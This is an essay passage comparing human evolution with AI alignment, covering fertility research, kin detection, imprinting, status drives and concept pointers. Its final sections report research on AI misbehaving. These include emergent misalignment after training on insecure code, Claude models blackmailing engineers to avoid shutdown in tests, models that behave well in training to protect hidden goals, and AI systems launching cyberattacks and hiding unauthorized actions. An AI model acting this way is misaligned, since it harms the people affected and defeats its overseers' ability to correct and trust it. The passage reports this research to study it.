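Sperm donation is an even easier way for a man to raise his fitness. A child conceived from his sperm carries as many of his alleles as a child he brings up, but requires only a few clinic visits from him. In the online dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a writer using the name TekhneMakre points out that men are rarely very interested in donating. Many clinics have to pay donors, though men would pay to donate if they wanted descendants above all.

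Most men never apply to donate sperm, even though some could father dozens of children this way. Others couldn't, since sperm banks reject most applicants, often because their sperm doesn't survive freezing well, and many countries limit how many families can use one donor.

In 2023 a Dutch court ordered Jonathan Meijer, a sperm donor who had fathered at least 550 children, to stop donating to new parents. Donald Cline, a fertility doctor in Indiana, secretly used his own sperm on patients and fathered at least 90. Jacob Cannell, the other participant in the dialogue, says that some men break the law to father children this way, which he takes as evidence that some humans strongly optimize for inclusive fitness. TekhneMakre agrees that Cline and the most prolific donors probably count, but thinks there are very few such people. Cannell also cites Elon Musk, who has many children, and TekhneMakre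 asks how many more Musk could have had by donating sperm.

Even the extreme cases are ambiguous. Meijer has said that he wanted to help people who couldn't have children. A man might also like the idea of having hundreds of children without caring whether his alleles become more common. These men's behavior comes close to maximizing fitness, but we can't infer what they want from it, any more than we can infer what a fig wasp wants from the sex ratio of its offspring.

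### Do small families pay off later?

Having fewer children could still be the best way to have many descendants. Lack explained clutch size with the same idea, since a bird with fewer chicks can feed each one better. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why the trade-off might be sharper in a modern economy. Children no longer earn their keep, and preparing them for skilled work takes a lot of time and money. Many researchers have therefore argued that small families may be adaptive, if the extra investment in each child eventually leads to more descendants.

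If a couple has n children, who have g children each on average, the couple has n × g grandchildren. A couple who stops at two children instead of four will therefore have more grandchildren only if the two average more than twice as many children each as the four would have had.

In 1995 the anthropologists Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues tested whether having fewer children leads to more grandchildren, using data on 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Men with fewer children had better-educated and better-paid children, but those children didn't have enough children of their own to make up for their fathers' smaller families. The men with the most children, more than twelve, had the most grandchildren. The most common number of children was two.

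Two generations might be too few for the benefits of wealth to appear, so Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) followed the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929. According to the Royal Society's summary, *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (2012), having fewer children raised the social and economic position of a person's descendants for up to four generations but reduced the number of descendants. The economic benefit was greatest in families that were already well off, which could most easily have afforded more children.

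The economists Oded Galor and Marc Klemp (2019) found a different pattern in older records, the genealogies of nearly half a million people in Quebec, mostly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They estimated how easily a couple conceived from the time between their wedding and first birth. Couples who conceived fastest had the most children, but those with moderate fertility had more descendants after several generations. The children of moderately fertile couples tended to do better, so more of the family line survived and reproduced.

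The Quebec result shows that more births didn't always mean more descendants. It doesn't show that anyone chose the best family size, because it concerns how easily couples conceived, which was mostly a matter of biology. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* similarly found that for poor, landless Finnish mothers in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, each additional child added less to the number of grandchildren, because children in larger families were less likely to survive and reproduce. Landowning women didn't face the same diminishing returns.

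Together these studies suggest that having fewer children led to more descendants when resources were scarce and many children died, but no longer does now that nearly all children survive. Modern parents may be responding sensibly to a trade-off that used to limit how many descendants people had and now mostly limits how much those descendants earn.

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, explain how this could happen. Among foragers, almost all wealth was food, and a well-fed woman conceived more easily, so extra income led to extra children without any planning. Money doesn't affect ovulation in this way. Parents also evolved to invest in a child's skills for as long as the investment seemed worthwhile. A forager's child could learn only so much about hunting, but employers keep rewarding more schooling, so parents keep paying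 for it and have fewer children. People also spend longer on their own education and on looking for a partner, and some then find it is too late to have children.

Robin Hanson argues in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* that fertility is low because people mistake their absolute wealth for high rank and put off children to rise further. On either account, low fertility results from a mismatch between evolved behavior and the modern environment.

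### How many children people want

Many people have fewer children than they would like. The UN's population agency surveyed 14,000 people in 14 countries, and most named two or three children as their ideal. Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis* reports that nearly one in five expected to have fewer than they wanted or none at all. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 45 percent of Americans said the ideal family has three or more children.

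Polls about the ideal family don't measure how many children people plan to have, and some of the decline in fertility reflects what people want. The Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 47 percent of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely ever to have children. Of these, 57 percent said a major reason was that they just didn't want to.

If everyone had the number of children they call ideal, birth rates in rich countries would rise above replacement but stay far below ten children per woman. Someone who wanted descendants as an end in itself would value a fourth child about as much as a third. Most people instead seem to want the experience of having a family, and two or three children are enough for that.

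Even so, many people care a great deal about having children who are genetically their own. In vitro fertilization (IVF), in which an egg is fertilized outside the body, has produced more than ten million babies. The treatment is often painful and expensive. Couples usually turn to donated eggs or sperm only after attempts with their own have failed or when they have no other choice.

People also favor close relatives. In 1987, Martin Smith, Bradley Kish and Charles Crawford published a study of 1,000 wills from British Columbia. Apart from what went to spouses, people left most of their property to relatives with a relatedness of 1/2, mainly their children. About 8 percent of the total went to relatives with a relatedness of 1/4, such as nieces and grandchildren, and less than 1 percent to cousins. This is roughly what we would expect from Hamilton's rule, though familiarity could also explain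 it, since people tend to know their children better than their cousins.

*Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 1999) compared the time and money that men in Albuquerque gave to children, including help with college. To separate relatedness from other reasons for generosity, it grouped the children by whether the man was their genetic father and whether he was still with their mother. Men invested more in their genetic children, and also more in the children of their current partners. A man may therefore pay for his stepdaughter's college to keep her mother happy, which could have raised his fitness in the past, or because he loves his stepdaughter.

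Income provides another test, because richer people should have more children if people turn resources into offspring. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in modern societies did not have more children, and Liu and Lummaa (2013) credit his challenge with drawing evolutionary biologists to the subject. Later studies that separated the sexes found that the old link between wealth and number of children partly survives in men. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet (2008) found that richer British men had more children, mainly because poorer men were more likely to have none. Martin Kolk (2022) found the same link between income over men's whole working lives and number of children among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970.

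Richer men may have more children because women prefer them as partners, as women probably did in the past. But the effect is small compared with the number of children these men could support. A millionaire who could support thirty children usually has two or three and spends his money on other things, such as a larger house.

### Family planning before contraception

Sotala thinks contraception is a misleading example of people abandoning what selection favored. People have always been able to limit their families, because a baby that nobody looks after will die. Sotala cites anthropological accounts that the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, who were a heavy burden on parents constantly moving through dangerous forest, and that the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide.

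If sex had been the only drive that led to descendants, our ancestors would have had babies and then let them die. Selection must also have favored wanting to have children and care for them. Sotala thinks people weigh these desires against others, such as comfort and friendship, differently depending on their circumstances. Foragers tend to want fewer children than farmers, whose children can help with the work. Hanson has suggested that wealthy people today may be returning to something like a forager's preferences. If so, the mind that selection built still works as it always did.

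There is good evidence that people limited how many children they had before modern contraception. But killing or neglecting a baby could sometimes raise a forager's fitness. Suppose each child has a 40 percent chance of surviving if a mother tries to raise two small children at once, and a 90 percent chance if she raises only one. She can expect 0.8 surviving children if she tries to raise both and 0.9 if she raises one. In a rich country, giving up a second child hardly changes the first child's chance of surviving.

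American women today also raise fewer children than women in foraging societies did. Foraging women typically gave birth to five or six children, and nearly half of all children died before adulthood, so a woman might raise about three. An American woman today has 1.6 on average and almost certainly raises all of them. Gao, replying to Sotala, makes the more general point that people still have the drives that selection gave them, but those drives now lead to fewer and fewer children.

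Sotala accepts that birth rates have fallen but gives more weight to the fact that most people still want children and work hard to raise them. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22 percent of people had no children and wanted none, so the desire for children remains common. Both positions can be right, because the desires that people weigh against each other may not have changed even though the resulting choices have moved far from what would maximize fitness.

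### Children without genomes

Soares agrees that most people want children and love the ones they have. He argues that people still aren't fitness maximizers, because they regularly trade fitness away for other things and don't love their children for their genes.

One of Soares's thought experiments concerns the pleasure people take in beautiful scenery, which may have evolved because it led our ancestors to safe places with plenty of food. Imagine that someone offers to replace this pleasure with a mechanism that finds such places more reliably. If losing your taste for art would make you less attractive, they will adjust your looks to compensate. A fitness maximizer would accept the offer, but Soares would refuse it. Some people might refuse only because they wouldn't trust anyone to alter their brain, but most would probably also feel that they were losing something they valued for its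 own sake.

Soares's other example is more relevant. In it, your children give up their biological bodies and live on as minds running on computer chips. He thinks you would still love them, even though they no longer had genomes, and wouldn't think that almost everything worth caring about had been lost.

Nobody has faced that choice, but families with adopted or donor-conceived children face a milder version of it. In long-running studies of British families, the psychologist Susan Golombok and her colleagues have found that parents who used donated eggs or sperm are generally as close to their children as other parents. Parents may strongly prefer a genetic child beforehand and still love a child who isn't genetically theirs. That preference is some evidence that people value relatedness, but relatedness seems to be one consideration among several.

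Soares concedes that loving children looks "pretty close" to valuing fitness. He thinks the two goals diverge as people gain more power to get what they want, because the best way to satisfy one goal is rarely the best way to satisfy a similar one. A subsistence farmer who loves children and one who wants gene copies would both try to keep their sons and daughters fed. With advanced technology, the parent who loves children might help them become non-biological, while the one who wants gene copies might fill warehouses with frozen embryos.

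He separates this from a more controversial claim, that a future run by an AI that cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness would be very bad. People could accept everything he says about parents and still doubt the claim about AI.

### The argument from population growth

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, argues that the focus on motives overlooks the obvious fact that humans are extremely successful. He measures fitness by the number of copies of human genes. He counts a typical great ape species as a mild success and scores humans more than 10,000 times higher. Other great apes number in the hundreds of thousands at most, so a human population of eight billion fits his estimate.

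Cannell sees proxies as part of the solution. A brain that runs on about 20 watts can't calculate how every action affects its genes, so selection gave it many overlapping drives. Some individuals in any species fail to reproduce, and selection depends on such failures. If intelligence had broken the connection between brains and fitness, we might find the ruins of clever species that became too absorbed in other things to reproduce, but nobody has found any.

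The missing ruins are weak evidence because, as far as we know, only one species on Earth has ever built a civilization. Cannell also acknowledges that we wouldn't be here to discuss the question if our own ancestors had died out in this way.

The main objection is that selection favors alleles for becoming more common *relative to their rivals*, not for being numerous. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an allele that inclines people toward small families and 1,000 of a rival that inclines them toward large ones. Each copy of the first leaves 1.5 copies on average per generation, and each copy of the second leaves 2.5. After five generations there are about 7,600 copies of the small-family allele and 97,700 of its rival. The small-family allele has done very well by Cannell's measure, because it is more than seven times as numerous as before. But its share has dropped from 50 percent to about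 7 percent, and selection is removing it.

An allele can also spread while average reproduction falls, as happened when trees replaced bushes. It can even drive its species extinct.

Cannell finds it absurd to score extinction as a success. A gene that reached every member of a species by reducing its population from a million to ten would get a perfect score on relative frequency. He also argues that selection acts on groups and species, where genes that destroy their hosts lose out. TekhneMakre replies that selection among alleles within a species accounts for the great majority of human design. That seems right, so relative frequency is the better measure of whether humans ended up with the objective that shaped them. Population size is a better measure of whether a species has flourished.

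A large population is also weak evidence of what its members want. A commenter on Cannell's essay suggests measuring success by total body mass, and notes that cattle would then beat humans, because people breed them for food. There are well over a billion cattle, and none is trying to spread its genes. Human numbers grew mainly because farming and medicine kept more children alive, and people wanted food and healthy children for their own sake. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance that the world's population will peak within this century. If population size were the test of human motives, an advance in farming or contraception could change the result even if those motives stayed the same.

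TekhneMakre argues that technology gives people power they can use for almost any purpose, and that population growth has been one side effect. So to learn what humans want, you have to look at what they do once they are rich enough to choose, and rich people mostly choose small families. Cannell regards predictions that humans will eventually abandon their genes as speculation, since it hasn't happened yet.

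Cannell's conclusion about AI is more limited than his title suggests. He expects a population of AI systems to be well aligned on the whole, even if many individual systems are not, just as he thinks the human population has been well aligned with genetic fitness. He doesn't extend this to a single AI that suddenly takes over the world, and compares that case to a medieval person taking over the world by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the world under that person would still score reasonably well on fitness, and says similar odds for an AI would leave a high risk of disaster.

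### Selection for existence

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, takes a still broader view of what natural selection favors in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2023). She accepts that people who wanted to spread their genes would have used their new wealth to raise families of fifty. But she thinks natural selection in the broadest sense favors anything that tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humans may be unusually good at existing, since they could spread through the galaxy and last for an extremely long time. Grace finds it surprising that urges suited to life 200,000 years ago might lead to this, though she also sees a large chance that humans will destroy themselves first.

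One commenter calls this group selection under another name, since the equations that describe how alleles spread contain no term for a species' total existence. Another says that wanting to survive and control resources is useful for almost any goal. Humans may colonize the galaxy for art, adventure or profit, so colonizing it wouldn't show that they had inherited a goal of existing.

Grace's broader standard is also too easy to meet. A universe of scattered rocks would satisfy it, and so would an AI that killed everyone and then lasted for a billion years. Her essay does make it harder to say what would count as failure in the distant future. If people replaced their DNA with a better material, they would stop copying their genes but might preserve much else about themselves. A third commenter thinks there is no correct answer to whether that would satisfy natural selection's objective,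 because nothing in our ancestors' history separated copying genes from preserving the rest. Turner's hard drives full of genomes raise the same problem.

### Selection on fertility today

Natural selection still acts on people even when families are small. Some people have no children and others have six, and any allele that affects how many they have will become more or less common.

Suppose half the couples in a country have one child and half have three. The average couple has two, but three quarters of the children grow up in the larger families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If differences in family size have a heritability of 0.2, the next generation will have about 2 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 2.1 children per couple, assuming nothing else changes.

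Researchers have found signs of such changes. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, the average age at which women had their first child fell from about 26 to 22 between 1799 and 1940. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues concluded in 2011 that genetic change accounted for part of the fall. In Iceland, Augustine Kong and colleagues found in 2017 that alleles associated with more schooling had become slightly rarer over the twentieth century, because people who carried more of them had fewer children and had them later.

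Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that heritable differences would eventually push birth rates back up and that the UN's forecasts wrongly leave this out. So far, though, culture and economics have changed birth rates much faster than genes could. In 1994, women averaged four or more children in about four out of ten countries. By 2024, roughly one generation later, a third of those countries had fallen below 2.1 children per woman.

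If modern conditions lasted long enough, selection would probably make people want children more strongly, since a desire for sex no longer guarantees any. It could also favor people who dislike contraception or often forget to use it. Neither change requires anyone to care about genes. Someone who wants many children and someone who wants to spread their alleles will contribute equally to the next generation if each raises six children. The second would have more reason to donate sperm, though, and any alleles that inclined Meijer to donate have already passed to many of his 550 children.

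## Could selection have pointed at a concept of fitness that brains already held?

People can learn what inclusive fitness is from a biology book, so no gene has to encode the idea. Selection might therefore have needed to add only a small brain mechanism that made people want fitness once they understood it. Writers on AI alignment call such a mechanism a pointer, because it ties motivation to a concept in the learner's world model without specifying the concept itself. Some animal and human drives seem to work roughly this way, but they rely on cues that inclusive fitness doesn't provide.

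### Supplying a concept or only a connection

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to protect dogs. She could write a program that recognizes dogs of every breed, in any posture and any light, and reward the robot whenever the program detects that a dog is safe. Or she could let the robot explore until it learns to tell dogs from other things, find the part of its world model that becomes active around dogs, and connect the reward to that part. With the second method, she doesn't have to specify the concept of a dog herself, because the robot has already learned it.

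Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an early and influential paper on how AI systems might acquire their own goals. Training could build its objective directly into a system's goals, or the system could learn about the objective while learning about the world, and its goals could then come to refer to what it had learned.

Conditional description length measures how much the second method saves. K(x | W) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given W as input, where W is the learner's world model. Suppose the robot's world model is a numbered list of 1,024 concepts, including dogs. Giving a concept's number takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If defining a dog in terms of camera pixels takes 50,000 bits (an invented figure), then K(dog) is 50,000 but K(dog | W) is only about 10.

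A target that isn't on the list can still have a short description if its parts are on it. With entries for "me", "child of" and "alive", the phrase "my living grandchildren" takes about 40 bits, because it uses four entries of about 10 bits each, counting "child of" twice. Inclusive fitness takes 10 bits for a geneticist who already has the concept. Someone who knows about families but not genes would have to build relatedness, populations and reproductive costs from everyday ideas, which might take several hundred bits. The length of a description therefore depends on the world model, which acts as part of the reference language.

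The two kinds of description length are related by

K(x) ≤ K(W) + K(x | W) + a constant,

since one way to describe x in full is to describe the world model and then add the pointer. An animal gets most of W from experience, so its genome has to encode only a brain that can learn, plus the pointer. That could explain how a small genome produces such elaborate wants. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that our inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult likes and desires would take millions or billions.

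### Finding the concept in a brain

The engineer can use a 10-bit pointer only if the robot already has a concept of dogs and she can read the list. No human brain contained the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century. Hamilton introduced it only two or three generations ago, far too recently for selection to have built a mechanism that uses it. A mutation that made people want inclusive fitness as soon as they had the concept would have done nothing for our ancestors, who lacked it.

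That still leaves the simpler concept of surviving grandchildren, which people have had for much longer. The difficulty is that the genome would have to locate this concept in the brain. Turner's *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is, but the programmer can't know before training which circuits will represent trees, and so can't write code in advance that uses them to count trees. A genome likewise has to specify a brain's wiring before that brain has learned anything. It can connect a reward to nerve cells in the eye, which grow in predictable places, and so might include a crude detector for cute faces. Turner thinks it can't include a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, their family or a person of higher status.

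One reply is that brains might store the same concept in roughly the same place. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind develop very different functional areas. If a circuit made sighted people care about others by checking the usual location of the concept "person", it would check the wrong place in a blind person's brain, and blind people would care less about others. Turner doesn't believe they do. In 2022 he put the chance that the genome has access to several of the mental events on his list at 3 percent.

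Each brain's numbered list puts the concepts in a different order. Entry 517 might be "dog" in one brain and "river" in another, so a genome that always connected the reward to entry 517 would hit the right concept about one time in a thousand. A working pointer has to identify the concept by something that stays the same from brain to brain, such as the sights and sounds that activate it. "Whatever is most active while something warm feeds me" might take 200 bits, far more than 10 but far less than 50,000. The number of bits depends mainly on whether a good cue exists, and hardly at all on how long a definition of the concept would be.

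Grandchildren provide poor cues because a grandchild looks and sounds like any other child in the camp. A desire for *more* grandchildren concerns children who don't yet exist, so there is nothing to see or hear. This is probably the best explanation of why selection didn't add a desire for descendants to hunger and lust, a question Yudkowsky's history left open. People do love the grandchildren they have, but that love could come from ordinary cues such as a small face and years of contact.

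Several commenters think Turner underrates what genes can do with cues. One describes "proxy matching", in which a simple inborn circuit responds to something that usually accompanies the target early in life, and a learned circuit gradually takes over. The commenter says this explains typical mistakes, such as getting angry at inanimate objects. A later, critical review points out that evolution had built chemical systems for hunger, fear and mating long before large brains. The newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting signals from the body, so the thought of a dangerous-looking man with a weapon becomes linked to the old fear system without any circuit having to find that thought.

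Turner agrees that the essay should have discussed these older systems, but asks for evidence that they give genes access to abstract concepts. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as access, since Turner accepts that genes can steer learning through the senses. On both views, a learned concept of fitness would have nothing in the body to become linked to, because no hormone or feeling tracks how many descendants a person will have.

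### How a chick finds its mother

A newly hatched chick needs to stay close to its mother, but its genes can't specify what she in particular looks like. It solves this by filial imprinting, in which a young animal learns the features of something it meets soon after birth and then prefers to stay near it. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) describes a widely held theory that imprinting in chicks involves two processes.

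The first is an inborn attraction. Chicks that have never seen another animal approach a model of a jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, responding mainly to its head and neck. The attraction is crude enough that they also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* lists other inborn preferences, including the color red and things that move by themselves. In normal conditions, these preferences lead the chick to a hen.

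The second process is learning. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks can tell it from another with similar plumage. A nerve poison that impairs this learning leaves the inborn attraction intact, so the two must depend on different mechanisms. Early in the learning process, chicks prefer things that look slightly unfamiliar. McCabe suggests that this preference helps a chick learn what its mother looks like from different angles, so that its brain can combine those views into a representation of a single individual.

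This avoids Turner's problem because the attachment forms together with the memory of the mother, so the genome doesn't need to specify where that memory will be. Chicks first store it in a known region of the forebrain. Over the next day, a second store can form elsewhere, in a place researchers haven't yet identified. Some chicks keep their preference even after researchers surgically destroy the first region on both sides of the brain.

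Animals can even imprint on a relation between objects. McCabe describes an experiment in which ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects with either the same shape or different shapes. They then chose between two new pairs, one matching and one mismatched. Ducklings that had imprinted on a matching pair preferred the new matching pair, and the others preferred the mismatched one. The result was similar with color instead of shape. So a fairly simple mechanism can make an animal follow something more abstract than any particular sight.

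Imprinting can go wrong because a young animal attaches to whatever provides the cue at the right time. Chicks that spend 15 minutes with a rotating red box, lit from inside, still prefer it to a blue cylinder two days later. Imprinting normally happens only during a sensitive period in the first few days after hatching, so a chick that imprints on the wrong mother may be unable to switch later. An animal could imprint on fitness only if something that reliably represented fitness were present during its first days, and the closest thing to that is its mother.

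### How people recognize their siblings

Hamilton's rule depends on relatedness, r, which people cannot observe directly. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the human brain estimates r for each familiar person and uses the same estimate both to decide how much to help that person and to avoid sex with close relatives. They argue that the brain's choice of cues for this estimate must be inborn, because a child could learn which cues indicate relatedness only by already knowing how closely related people are.

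Lieberman and colleagues expected people to recognize siblings by two cues. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which for most of human history almost certainly meant that the baby was a sibling. A younger child never saw its older siblings as newborns, so it has to rely on a weaker cue, the number of years they lived together while growing up.

They surveyed more than 600 people about their siblings. Younger siblings who had spent more years with an older sibling reported helping that sibling more, feeling more disgust at the idea of sex with them, and objecting more strongly to incest in general. When older siblings had seen their mother care for the baby, years together predicted none of these things. Having seen the mother with the baby correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after controlling for years together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24,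 but only at 0.04 after controlling for having seen the mother with the baby.

These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in helping. Families also differ in many ways that a survey can't control for. But moral objections to incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex and not with one of the same sex, which makes it less likely that years together simply reflect a stable or traditional home.

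The number of years people had lived with a sibling predicted their feelings toward that sibling better than their beliefs about whether the two were genetically related. It still had an effect when people knew that the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a later study of families with children from different relationships, also found that living together mattered more than genetic relatedness.

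These people had the concept of a genetic sibling and could apply it correctly. If selection had tied their feelings to that concept, the feelings would have followed their beliefs about who their siblings were. Instead, selection seems to have tied the feelings mainly to an estimate of kinship based on old cues. So having the concept of fitness would not necessarily have led anyone to want fitness.

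### Is social status a counterexample?

The desire for social status seems harder to explain by simple cues. Eli Tyre (2024), in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, argues that selection gave people a lasting desire for something abstract. Status can come from things as different as military success and technical skill, yet people learn to recognize it in the culture they grow up in. They also pursue it for decades, through careers that didn't exist when the desire evolved.

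Tyre later called the post badly written and restated the argument more narrowly. Tyre had once believed that selection could make people want only things close to the senses, such as sweetness or orgasm, and so could never have made them want fitness itself. Male sexual preferences fit that belief, since learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to men who like her smooth skin or long legs. But status doesn't fit it, because nobody can list the sights and sounds that define status, and people seek prestige on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. Tyre infers that selection can sometimes turn an abstract concept into a long-term goal, but doesn't claim that selection succeeded with humans overall or that AI alignment will be easy.

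In a footnote to the original post, Tyre raised a serious objection: people may only seem to pursue status accurately because "status" is our name for whatever they turned out to pursue. A later reviewer adds that if our genes had led us to seek slightly different things, we would have called those things status instead. People also don't pursue the broader concept of status that covers other animals. The reviewer learned that being groomed is a sign of status in some primates, but didn't start looking for chances to be groomed.

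Inclusive fitness isn't open to this objection, because biologists define it without looking at what people want. Another commenter separates four things that Tyre's argument treats as one. People can be motivated by their picture of the world rather than by immediate sensations, and they can plan over many years. Both are common in the pursuit of status, as well as in romance and having children. It is much rarer for all of someone's motives in an area to serve one purpose, or for that purpose to match an independently defined target. The commenter hasn't seen anyone define status precisely enough to check.

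At lunch a boy might want a seat at the popular table, and in the evening he might dream of being a movie star. An observer can describe both as seeking status, but the boy may have no concept that connects them.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, proposes a mechanism that would produce such behavior without a pointer to status. He thinks people have an inborn "approval reward" that makes them feel good when someone else, especially a friend or someone they admire, has positive feelings while thinking about or interacting with them. The same mechanism makes disapproval feel bad.

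The brain must detect what another person feels without observing it directly. Byrnes proposes that we use the same concepts for other people's feelings as for our own. Suppose a girl feels sad whenever she loses a game. Her brain links losing with its own signals of sadness, which come from circuits in predictable places. When she sees her friend Drew lose, she thinks of Drew and of losing, and the thought sets off a faint version of the same signals. An inborn circuit can respond to those signals without finding the concept "Drew is sad" anywhere in her world model.

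The reward can then spread beyond face-to-face meetings, because imagining someone's approval produces some of the same signals. This would explain why strangers' praise on a forum feels good, and why people follow the fashions of those they admire. Byrnes thinks most people imagine how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day.

In a reply to Tyre, Byrnes says the trick works for some social goals but not for arbitrary concepts like inclusive fitness. Happiness has its own signals in everyone's brain, which give the learned concept "happy" a fixed connection to inborn circuits. High inclusive fitness has no feeling of its own that could provide such a connection. Tyre had suggested that people might seek status rather than fitness either because status seekers left more descendants or because status was easier to encode. Byrnes's account fits the second explanation better but doesn't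 rule out the first.

The theory is speculative because it relies on groups of neurons, probably in the hypothalamus, that Byrnes says nobody has yet identified. But it fits some odd behavior. Byrnes describes an eight-year-old who begs an adult to watch him beat a video game and beams afterward, although the adult has twice said he doesn't care. The boy loves the game and assumes the adult does too. Powerful people who surround themselves with flatterers make a similar mistake, since they feel approved of without getting much real approval. Byrnes says people might also become addicted to AI companions that always praise them, which would separate approval from status even more clearly.

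Tyre is right that selection can produce more than a taste for particular sensations. But the example doesn't show that selection could have attached a desire to any concept people already had. Approval is unusually easy to want, because people smile, frown and otherwise show their feelings all the time.

### Concepts in language models

Our ancestors had drives long before anyone had a concept of fitness. Developers of language models work in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, which gives it concepts such as honesty, cruelty and consent, and then train it to behave well. K(human values | world model), the information needed to specify human values to a model that already has such concepts, might therefore be small even if a full definition of human values would be extremely long.

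Matthew Barnett made a related argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He pointed out that developers could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, whether an outcome was good or bad, and it would judge about as well as most people. Earlier writers on AI risk had expected it to be very hard to build anything that could tell good outcomes from bad ones so reliably, and Barnett thought they should now be more optimistic about that part of the problem.

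Yudkowsky, Soares and others replied that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty is making it care about them. A skilled con artist, for example, understands honesty very well because he needs to know what honest people expect. Hubinger and colleagues had described a worse possibility in 2019, in which a system understands its training objective and behaves well during training only to protect some other goal.

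The reply doesn't refute Barnett, who had said he wasn't claiming that GPT-4 cared about human values. If a model contains a good concept of human values, developers no longer need to write one, and the thousand-byte specification in Arbital's example is the wrong thing to count. They still have to connect the model's motivation to that concept rather than to a similar one. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that training can make such connections with surprisingly little data, but that they often aren't the ones developers intended.

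In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an AI gave users code with security holes without warning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

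In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers examined models with this problem and found a pattern of internal activity that is strongest when a model reads the words of immoral characters. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model behave badly, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to correct the misalignment.

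The 6,000 examples of insecure code don't define malice, so the training must have drawn on a concept of a malicious character that the model already had. If a model can imitate a million characters, choosing one takes only about 20 bits, and 6,000 examples could easily supply that. But the model also praised enslaving humans, which nobody involved had tried to teach it, so developers can also connect training to an existing concept by accident.

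Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, has deliberately tried to make better connections. In its tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to prevent this, using the average result of three tests in which a model could use blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

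| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice was the most surprising success because it contained no cases in which the AI itself faced temptation. It also used only a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of examples above it. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and when the researchers left out this step, the rate was 19 percent.

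Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. They think Claude had been falling back on what it had learned about AIs from science fiction. In a test involving cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. Some of its good behavior was evidently tied to the character called Claude rather than to a general concept of acting well.

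These results support the idea that training can use concepts a model already has, but most of the experiments used older models, and all the tests were artificial. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases similar to the test improved the test score without improving behavior on separate audits. They also warn that a model might learn to recite the constitution without adopting it.

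Later experience at Anthropic has been less encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

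Kutasov and colleagues measured particular methods on particular tests, while Lindsey gives an overall judgment about training, so both could be right. A model could have the right concept and still learn the wrong goal if four concepts in its world model fit every training example equally well: what is good, what is good in a chat, what Claude would do, and what graders reward. Choosing one of the four takes only 2 bits of information, but a million more examples on which all four agree would provide none of it.

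Explanations may help because they rule out some of these candidates. Refusing to blackmail someone fits all four. A good explanation of why blackmail is wrong in a dilemma that someone else faces gives less support to a rule about how Claude behaves in its own tests. The explanation is weaker evidence against the fourth candidate, because a model that cared only about what graders reward could also learn to write good explanations.

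## Does description length predict how hard a target is to hit?

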